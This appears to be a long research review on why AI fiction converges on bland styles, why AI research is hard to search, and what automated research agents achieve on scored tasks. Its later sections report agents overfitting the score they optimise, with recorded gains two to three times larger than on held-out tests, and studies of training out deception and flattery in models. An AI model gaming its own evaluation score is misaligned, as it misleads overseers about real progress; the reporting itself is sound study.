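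The two groups of readers also disagreed about the unmodified models, so a company that trained on the general readers' votes would have pushed its model towards prose that the experts disliked. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons people gave in a version of this experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, while the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and particular uses of imagery and syntax. This is some evidence for a judge ceiling, though wanting clarity isn't a mistake. The general readers' low agreement could come from conflicting tastes or from guesswork. It was not all guesswork, because as a group they had a clear favourite, but only showing people the same pair again would separate the two explanations.

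Fine-tuning may have worked partly by removing the models' habits. An AI-text detector caught 97% of the excerpts from the original models but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the excerpts that the detector scored as most likely to be AI, but clichés and the other stylistic features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured accounted for only 16% of that tendency. Most of what the experts disliked has therefore not been identified. The task also gave everyone a known author's style to aim for, which a writer starting a new novel does not have.

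*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) provides more direct evidence about judges. On its test, leading language models barely beat chance at picking the better of two pieces of writing, although they excelled at reasoning. A smaller model trained for this task got 74% right. When the smaller model chose among many revisions of a draft, experienced writers preferred its choice 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when it had rated the difference in quality as clear. The improvement came from selecting better writing that was already among the revisions.

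Language models may have become better judges since then, but greater skill might not remove their weakness in judging replies that people disagree about. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and choices from 25 people for each item in a set of open-ended requests. Reward models and language-model judges tracked human opinion less well on replies that divided the raters, even when the replies were of similar quality overall. A researcher can see from 25 opinions that people are divided, but most training data has far fewer opinions per item, so a split between readers looks like noise.

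Longer work is harder to assess, and a ceiling on ability remains possible there. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a model trained to write books, which beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the project's narrative tests. It scored 32% on keeping a mystery unresolved, while the two general models scored below 8%. Claude Opus 4.8 did better on three tests, including keeping a consistent viewpoint. The paper suggests that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at writing fiction, and an assistant that explains everything at once would spoil a mystery. But 32% is still low, and the team that built the model also designed the tests.

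Lambert doesn't think AI writing ability has a permanent ceiling. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he argues that someone could train a great AI writer but that nobody has much reason to. Style competes with many other training goals, raters paid per item have little incentive to spend time on difficult prose, and companies will not give up coding ability for a small market. He still doubts that even a dedicated project would come close to the best human writers within a few years.

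### Why so much of the writing is alike

A divided vote explains why a model settles on one style, but not why the style is so often a bland one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found one reason in the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct, and measured how predictable each reply was to a base model, one that has been through pretraining only. People tended to rate the more predictable reply as more helpful. The team describes the reward as

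*r* = *r*(true) + *α* log *π*₀(*y* | *x*)

where *r*(true) is the real usefulness of the reply, *π*₀ is the probability the base model gives it, and *α* is the raters' liking for the familiar. With no such bias *α* would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

With this bias in the reward, the ideal trained model raises the original probabilities to a power of *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*. Take three story openings of equal merit that the base model would write 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If *γ* is 5, training changes those shares to about 92%, 7% and 1%. The model now writes the most predictable opening nearly every time, although no reader thinks it better than the others. However, equally correct replies can differ in other ways, and raters may have preferred the more predictable one because it was clearer. The estimates also come from ratings of helpful answers,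 and readers of fiction might have a weaker preference for familiar text.

In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), researchers had models continue human fiction from an open website, a set of prompted stories and *The New Yorker*. The paper reports that each successive stage of post-training narrowed the variation on everything they measured.

Researchers disagree about how similar the results are. Jiang and colleagues had each model answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated texts score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models had similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. But two replies to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial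 Hivemind?* that 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 replies mentioned a river. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also often compare time to a river. Replies about time were also among the least varied across the twelve subjects tested.

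Different models' answers may be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When asked for original uses of everyday objects, models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers, with the average distance between them falling from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each request once, so the study doesn't show whether individual models have become more repetitive.

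Prompting can restore much of the variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several replies with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories by 20 models, in which the names Elara and Elias recur. Two random characters from a model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Banning the common names only made the models overuse others. Asking for several sets of names, and keeping a running count to avoid names already used, cut the chance to 0.4%.

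So the models can produce more variety than they usually do. Votes between two texts do little to reward that variety, because a reader judging one story can't see that many others also have a heroine called Elara. A model could therefore become much more repetitive across stories without losing votes.

### Whether writing has stopped improving

The clearest recent evidence comes from Arena (2026), a website where people choose between two models' replies. In its creative-writing table for 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 points, and Gemini 3 Pro, released a year earlier, had 1,484. On the usual chess-style scale, a 41-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, while a 70-point lead means winning 60%. Progress has also been uneven, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 1,492, below the older Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,498.

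In Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench*, professional writers judge creative, business and everyday writing, and they see larger differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 1015 and Claude Fable 5 scores 1118, while OpenAI's models rise from 955 for GPT-5.2 to 1061 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Opus models from 4.6 to 5 all score between 1038 and 1055, within one another's margins of error, so comparing only those models would suggest a plateau.

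The most useful difference between the two tables is in their scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's voters put the models 3 points apart, practically a tie, while Surge AI's writers put them 72 points apart. This is consistent with a judge ceiling. Surge AI says quick votes reward confident prose and polished formatting, and miss faults such as a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. The comparison is rough because the tasks and model settings differ and the two scales may not match exactly. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that expert judgement matters.

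These ratings are relative, so a model's rating can change when other models are added. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* gives this as a reason for freezing its copy of a story-writing benchmark that had switched to relative ratings. Within a single set of ratings, though, newer models are beating older ones, which would not happen if quality had stopped rising.

Todd also reports that about 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated and that they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI passages to ones by authors such as Cormac McCarthy more than half the time. These figures show that many readers accept AI prose, but they are weaker evidence that it is improving, since sales can rise just because books have become cheap to produce.

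Lambert's strongest example is now long non-fiction, which none of these votes measures well. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, he describes using models throughout writing his book. They found small errors across hundreds of pages and sometimes suggested a sentence he liked, but the chapters they wrote were muddled and had random conceptual mistakes. He thinks they save 10 to 20% of the effort, and expects people to write most of the best textbooks for another two to five years. This is one expert's experience, and he admits that few users make a model plan, draft and revise at length before it answers.

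His original claim that writing has saturated is therefore too strong. Short pieces are still improving, slowly according to public votes and faster according to professional writers. It is unclear whether long non-fiction has stalled, because nobody has measured it as carefully.

### How far research resembles writing

Lambert has since connected the two subjects more closely, arguing in the textbook essay that organising a field's knowledge is a kind of compression, that insight depends on it, and that models which can't explain established science are unlikely to make revolutionary discoveries. He published the essay on the day Anthropic reported that Claude had made some progress on the Riemann hypothesis. A proof produced with AI followed in November 2026. Evidently a model can contribute to very hard mathematics before it can write a good textbook. But others can check a proof, so the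 example does not settle what happens in fields where they can't check the results.

AI research is partly like mathematics in this respect, because experiments settle some of its disputes, such as whether a length penalty lowers accuracy. No comparable test can show that a reader who loves ornate prose is wrong. A reward based on an experiment's result has no 60% limit, no matter how much people disagreed beforehand.

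Other decisions are more like choosing a style, such as whether to make a model's answers shorter if that also makes it slightly less accurate and more curt. Choosing which problem to work on is similar. Suppose six of a company's ten senior researchers want to work on more efficient reasoning and four on better memory. A model trained on their votes, in the same way as the model that learned plain prose, would propose more efficient reasoning almost every time.

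A research team is better placed than a reader, however, because it can pursue both. One success can make up for several failures, even if most people didn't expect it. Variety is therefore more valuable in research than in a single story, and it is a bigger problem if AI models' research ideas turn out to be as alike as their metaphors.

The judge ceiling is probably the more serious worry for research. If experts rating research plans favour familiar ones, as the raters of ordinary replies did, training on their ratings would produce conventional plans. None of the writing studies tested this. However, many judgements about research can later be checked against results. A company could record what its researchers expected from each project, see who was right, and give their votes more weight, though each result might take months or years.

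The fine-tuning experiment would also be hard to repeat with research skill. GPT-4o could learn writing directly from an author's complete works, because every page shows the skill. A scientist's published papers mostly report the results of the projects they chose and leave out the ideas they dropped. A company's internal proposals and records of failed experiments come closer to what a model would need, if the company's researchers wrote down the reasons for their choices.

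## Why research is hard to search: many options, many goals, costly tests

Lambert expects AI research to level off because there are too many things to try and too many goals to satisfy at once.

### Counting the options

Suppose a team has thirty possible changes to its training recipe, and each can be on or off. That gives 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. If a trial run takes five minutes on one chip, trying them all on that chip would take about 10,000 years.

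Testing each change by itself takes only 30 runs, plus one of the unchanged recipe. But this misses interactions, where the effect of one change depends on whether another is present. Thirty changes make 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Improvements to language models do interact. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power various improvements save. They express each saving as a compute multiplier, where a method with a multiplier of 2 gets the same result with half the computing power. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined multiplier of 21.7, but the actual one was 7.9.

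Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found less interaction between two larger choices, the training recipe and the dataset. They trained small models on combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The separate effects of recipe and data, added together, explained 88% of the variation in scores. A team can therefore search for better recipes and better data mostly separately, at least in small models.

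### Telling a real gain from luck

Two runs of the same recipe give slightly different scores, because each starts from different random numbers. If the standard deviation between runs is *σ* and the team wants to detect an improvement of *δ*, the number of runs it needs for each version is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. When the improvement is as large as the variation between runs, the team needs 16 runs per version. Testing thirty changes and the original recipe then takes 496 runs, and testing every pair of changes takes another 6,960. Detecting an improvement half as large takes 63 runs per version.

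A better experimental design can reduce the number of runs needed. In a balanced set of 32 runs, each of the thirty changes is on in 16 runs and off in the other 16, so the same runs test all of them. This works only if the changes interact little and the team already knows how much its runs vary.

Small errors in measured loss also matter because pretraining loss falls very slowly as computing power rises. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if loss is proportional to *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is computing power, a small percentage change in loss corresponds to a percentage change 1/*α* times as large in computing power. With *α* at 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in computing power. Random variation of 0.5% in loss would make the estimated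 saving in computing power uncertain by about 10%, which is enough to hide many useful improvements.

### Results that change with scale

No company can afford to train a frontier model sixteen times to test one idea. Researchers test ideas on small models instead, and some of the results don't hold in large ones.

Optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters, are a well-studied example. The standard one is AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives, including some that their inventors had reported to be twice as fast. Many of those reports compared the new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, correcting only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as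 a well-tuned AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion.

In a more hopeful result, Qiu and colleagues found that three of the new optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and another setting were adjusted correctly for model size. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. A good idea can therefore seem to fail at scale because researchers carried over the wrong settings. The two teams still disagree about how much of the gain remains as models grow. Their largest models were hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones.

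The opposite mistake, rejecting an idea that would have worked in a large model, may be more harmful. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design that many language models used before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that at 2023 computing budgets, the switch to Transformers alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. All the improvements they considered cut it by a combined factor of about 20 at small scale and 3,360 at 2023 scale.

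Those larger figures are uncertain, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters and the estimate is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have scaled. But the pattern creates a problem for anyone screening ideas with small tests. If a change has a multiplier of 1.1 in a small test, and that multiplier grows by half with each tenfold increase in computing, it would reach about 12.5 after six such increases. In the small test, the benefit could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

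Tests on small models have also misled researchers about how to scale up. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending too much of a growing budget on a larger model and too little on more data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models tested. A 2022 DeepMind paper, known as Chinchilla, corrected the advice. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets.

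Most changes are easier to judge. Gundlach and colleagues removed several later refinements from a modern Transformer and found that the savings from them were about the same at every size tested. Small tests may be reliable for the many modest improvements, though not for the few that matter most.

Some improvements have no visible benefit in a small model. Patel and Han measured a multiplier of 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better recipes, but they warn against concluding that recipes matter less. Much of the research on recipes aimed to stop very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, and small runs rarely have these problems. Better data may also matter less in a large model, which has more room for material of mixed quality.

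### Many goals at once

Lambert says that in the last few per cent of post-training, it is very hard to improve one ability without damaging others. One reason is that measuring more things makes false alarms more likely. If a team checks a harmless change against twenty independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will give a false alarm. Ignoring small drops avoids the false alarms but lets real damage accumulate.

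Having several goals also makes it harder to say which recipe is best. A recipe is unbeaten if no other recipe does better on every measure. Among 1,000 recipes scored on one measure, only one is unbeaten. With two unrelated measures, about seven are unbeaten on average, and with ten measures about 765 are. Real measures tend to rise and fall together, so the true number would be smaller. But where they conflict, more experiments can't settle which unbeaten recipe is best. Someone has to decide, for example, how much gain in mathematical accuracy would justify a given loss in the quality of medical answers.

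A company can write that decision as a formula, with a weight for each measure, and have agents maximise the total. Choosing the weights is much harder, because they must still produce a good model after agents have run thousands of experiments and exploited flaws in the formula.

### When the goal itself is unclear

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the best reason to think that the target is narrower than Lambert suggests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict data. If he is right, a program can measure much of what matters by calculating one number, perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss.

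Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

But loss leaves out a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

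Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress doesn't show up as lower loss. Among open reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose about 52% as fast as they did among the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models are similar, a company that pursued only lower loss would neglect the source of about half its progress. The capability index is itself a proxy for what companies want, a model that people find useful for work no benchmark covers.

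### Automated search before language models

Researchers were trying to automate this kind of search long before language models could write code. AutoML, the precedent Lambert cites, included Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which settings to try next, and architecture search, in which a program chooses the design of a neural network.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used reinforcement learning to train one neural network to design others. Their system used 800 graphics processors to try 12,800 designs for a small image-recognition task, and the best performed about as well as those made by people. The next year Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he hoped that within three to five years such tools would let hundreds of thousands of developers design neural networks, something only a few people with PhDs could do at the time.

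Choosing settings at random turned out to be surprisingly hard to beat. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio explained part of the reason in 2012. Usually only a few settings matter much, but nobody knows in advance which ones. With two settings, nine runs in a three-by-three grid cover only three values of each, while nine random runs cover nine values of each, including the one that matters.

In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, with sensible shortcuts, did at least as well as a leading method of architecture search. People had already done most of the intelligent work by choosing good components for the possible designs, so almost any of those designs worked fairly well. The early searches did not include the Transformer among their possible designs, and human researchers invented it.

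Language models can propose any change they can write as code, rather than choosing from a fixed menu. They have also been trained on thousands of papers about which options tend to help, whereas an AutoML program started each problem with little more than the options it was given.

An experiment by He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, suggests how much that knowledge helps. They had an agent, usually running on Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly edit the code for a small training task, run it for up to five minutes, and keep each edit that improved a score. For comparison, they picked edits at random from a list the model had written at the start, so later choices could not benefit from earlier results.

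After 300 rounds, the adaptive agent had raised the score it was optimizing about twice as much as the random picks had. But on separate tests of the same ability, random choice was again a strong baseline, achieving roughly 80% to 98% of the agent's gain, depending on the task. Most of the useful knowledge was already in the model's opening suggestions, and much of what the agent added later improved only the score it was optimizing.

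### What narrows the search

Experienced researchers avoid most of the billion combinations by ruling out whole regions at once. One tool is a scaling law, an equation fitted to results from models of several sizes and extended to larger ones. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is computing power, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and *A* and *α* come from the data. Comparing two recipes at several sizes shows whether the gap between them is growing or shrinking. That can reveal an idea like the one whose multiplier started at 1.1, although the fitted curve can still be wrong far beyond the sizes tested, as it was in 2020.

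Small trial runs can also work like a tournament. A team might test 64 ideas with one unit of compute each, then the best 16 with four units each, the best four with 16 each, and the winner with 64. Each round uses 64 units, for a total of 256, while testing every idea at full size would use 4,096. The saving is worthwhile only if the early rounds keep the right ideas. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse before training ends, so comparing them halfway through could eliminate the better one.

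Theory sometimes removes an option from the search. Qiu and colleagues worked out mathematically how the learning rate should change as a model gets larger. For the Adam family of optimizers, which includes AdamW, a layer four times as wide needs roughly a quarter of the learning rate. Researchers can then find a good learning rate on a small, cheap model and calculate the rate for a large, expensive one. For some newer optimizers, the rules were imperfect at realistic model sizes, and the team needed additional techniques to correct them.

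Researchers use judgement to decide which ideas to test. If one idea in a hundred works and each takes 16 runs to test, a team needs about 1,600 runs on average to find one that works. If its researchers can pick ideas of which one in ten works, it needs about 160. This would save as much computing as cutting the computing used per run to a tenth, even though nine in ten of the ideas they picked would still fail.

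### Whether agents try different things

Lambert doubts in Interconnects that a company can make up for poor judgement by running thousands of agents, because similar models draw on the same distribution of solutions. Suppose each distinct approach has a 2% chance of working. A hundred agents trying a hundred different approaches have an 87% chance of at least one success. If they try only ten different approaches between them, the chance is 18%.

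He and colleagues found this kind of repetition over time. Over 500 rounds, their agent continued to edit different lines of code, and the text of its edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50 to 70%. The agent repeatedly returned to a few types of change that reliably raised its score, and its descriptions of them grew more like published abstracts. By round 300, the gains it recorded were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as those on separate tests.

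Separate attempts at a problem can be repetitive too. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code and data from five published AI papers but removed each paper's new method, so the agents had to invent their own. On one task, teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones, more than twenty attempts followed the same template under different names. Each trained a small add-on to the model and discouraged changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier categories. The agents often seemed to take their approach from methods already in the code, and they rarely searched the literature for alternatives, although the instructions encouraged it.

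More variety would not have been enough in those tests. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent the central idea of the missing method, it still usually failed to match the published result, because it could not implement the idea well. In the one case where an agent beat the published method, it found a different approach that complemented that method. These agents ran on GPT-5 and other models that are now about a year old.

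Letting agents talk to one another does not reliably help. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies this problem in groups of agents that write research proposals together. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) reports that some ways of organising the discussion make agents agree too early. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a virtual research community whose proposals scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent. The community did best with eight members and five rounds of discussion, so adding more agents did not always help.

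Scores like these can also miss repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas could each look new compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates, which someone would notice only by comparing the ideas with one another.

He and colleagues fixed some of the repetition with a system that favours neglected kinds of change, rejects ideas too similar to recent ones, and undoes recent edits when the agent's score rises too far above its score on a separate test. It raised the share of the agent's gains that carried over to tests the system had never used from 41% to 74%. The agent's own score was almost unchanged, so its real improvement was much larger for the same number of experiments. Simply making the model's choices more random barely helped.

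That comparison did not include a team of people, and human researchers follow fashions too. The results show that running more copies of an agent adds less than the number of copies suggests, but they do not show that AI models are more repetitive than teams of human researchers.

### Whether a wide space means a plateau

The chance of finding a good option by picking at random depends on the share of options that are good, not on the total number. Sixty random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5%, whether there are a thousand options or a billion. A team needs about 30,000 picks for the same chance of finding one of the best 1 in 10,000, and it must also be able to recognise it.

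Human researchers have faced the same wide space of options for decades without reaching a plateau. One earlier estimate is that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, though Gundlach and colleagues could account for only part of that gain. Lambert could answer that people made this progress with judgement that AI models lack. But then the predicted plateau would be due to that lack of judgement, and would end if models acquired it.

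A better argument for a plateau is that improvements get smaller as the easy ones run out. The number of runs needed to detect an improvement rises with the inverse square of its size, so an improvement one-tenth the size of the variation between runs needs about 1,570 runs per version. A team with a fixed budget would find fewer and fewer improvements, even if many remained. Faster agents would not help much if most of the cost was computing power for the experiments.

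Larger budgets and new directions can both work against this. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some ideas become valuable only at larger scale, so the supply of good ideas can grow as companies build larger computers. Reinforcement learning gave o3 its large gain over GPT-4o, though loss had hardly changed. Lambert accepts that AI will make the industry extremely good at incremental improvement, but he doubts AI will find the next change of direction as big as reinforcement learning.

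Todd argues that finding a better learning algorithm is itself a checkable task, since a company can train a model with the new algorithm and see whether it learns faster. Many improvements in the field can be checked this way. Patel and Han cite a similar point from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by testing. For such improvements, having many options is a problem mainly because testing them costs money, and agents that run cheap experiments day and night should make steady progress.

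The check is less helpful for an idea like the Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, because a quick, small test may show little benefit. A large test is convincing but may take up computing power that a company could have used for its next model. A person or a model therefore has to decide whether an idea deserves the large test before there is good evidence that it works.

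## What AI agents achieve when the research goal is one number

If a quick test shows whether a change helps, an agent can search for improvements unsupervised. A person picks a score, and the agent runs experiments for hours or days to improve it. Some of the most impressive results in AI research done by AI come from this kind of search.

### One round of autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), released in March, is the best-known example. It trains a small language model on one graphics processor and has three main files. A person writes instructions in plain English in one file. The agent edits the training file, which contains the model's design, optimizer and settings. The third file prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The agent also may not install extra software (techntrek, 2026).

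Each round has five steps:

1. The agent looks at the code and earlier results and proposes a change, such as a deeper model.
2. It edits the training file.
3. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
4. It reads the score.
5. If the score has improved, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The next round starts from whatever the agent has kept. At this pace it gets through about 100 experiments in a night.

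The score is a form of pretraining loss called bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *pₙ*) / number of bytes

Each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in a text it had not seen. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so a score of 1 means the text could be compressed to an eighth of its size using the model's predictions. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. With longer word fragments in its vocabulary, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token would rise even if it predicted the text equally well.

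The time limit makes very different changes comparable. A larger model usually learns more from each piece of text but gets through less text in five minutes, and the score shows which effect was stronger. However, the best training setup depends on the machine, and an idea that helps only after longer training will score badly.

### Gains in speed and loss

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, according to *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, a *Fortune* article by Kahn (2026). When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger but still small model, it trained 11% faster. The time it took to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. In one case, the agent noticed that the code did not apply the usual restraint on size to some of the model's parameters, an omission its human developers had missed. About 97%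 of the experiments led to no improvement, but each took only five minutes.

Some agents do worse than random search, which proved hard to beat in AutoML. In *research loops and self-improvement*, Saponati (2026) ran a similar loop ten times with each of three OpenAI models and compared the results with those from randomly chosen settings. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex-spark beat the random settings, but GPT-5.3-codex did not. It mostly adjusted the learning rate, while the other two also changed the structure of the model being trained.

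The company Recursive has built a larger system, which runs many lines of experiments at once, combines the promising ones and checks whether each gain was due to luck. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) gives results on three tasks. On Karpathy's task, the system reached 0.9109 bits per byte. The previous best, 0.9372, came from several dozen people working with hundreds of agents. On the second, it cut the time to train a small model from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On the third, it optimized 235 programs for graphics chips and raised their average score from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

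Recursive also started its system from a plain Transformer instead of Karpathy's carefully tuned one. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344, again better than the group's best. Recursive points out that the underlying models may already have learned many of the published techniques in training. Even so, the system had to find a combination that worked well together.

Anthropic reports much larger gains in a test it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests for correct results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

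Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should expect the same speed-up in real training. Recursive's system, for example, gained only 2.2 seconds, or about 3%, on code that people had already competed to make fast. The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that the models improved, because they started from the same code. The human figure does not show how far a person could get in several weeks.

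### Open problems with a score

A problem can have a clear score even when nobody knows how to solve it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents working on one such problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. This question stands in for whether people can supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters to label which of two chat replies was better. It often got this wrong, and a model with 4 billion parameters had to learn from its labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

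*G* = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy with the method under test. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, *S* would be 79.4% for a method that recovered 97% of the gap and 64.6% for one that recovered 23%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another. Several succeeded in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

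The comparison gave the agents two advantages. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. They could also submit as many answers as they liked to the final test, so they could adapt their methods to it. The team therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects, changing only their settings. The best one worked on both mathematics and programming. The other worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much worse there.

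The team also tried one of the top methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score by only half a point, which could be due to chance. The team suspects that asking for a one-token choice was too crude a way to draw out the model's opinions, so a better version might still work. Even so, the result shows that much work can remain after an agent achieves a high score.

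*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, included tests of generalization. They chose ten faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it. In each attempt, an agent trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour.

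The agents' score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark.

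For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, so much of the success depended on people choosing a varied set of benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, it closed 85% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts.

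Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a researcher's idea and 30 times without one, and performance was similar. When a test takes half an hour and agents can run 150 of them, the quality of the first idea seems to matter little. The agents could also read the published literature, so this does not show that they could work without any human ideas.

The agents' methods had a drawback that the score didn't measure. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. Yet instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed because the test had only 200 questions, too few to rule out chance as the cause of drops that large. Lambert describes this trade-off in post-training.

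In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This experiment was much closer to building a real frontier model, although the agent could change only the data and was optimizing the score on the same audit used to judge the result.

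### Training a model for one test

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more of the post-training process. An agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small base model's score on one benchmark. It has internet access but gets no starting code or training data. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

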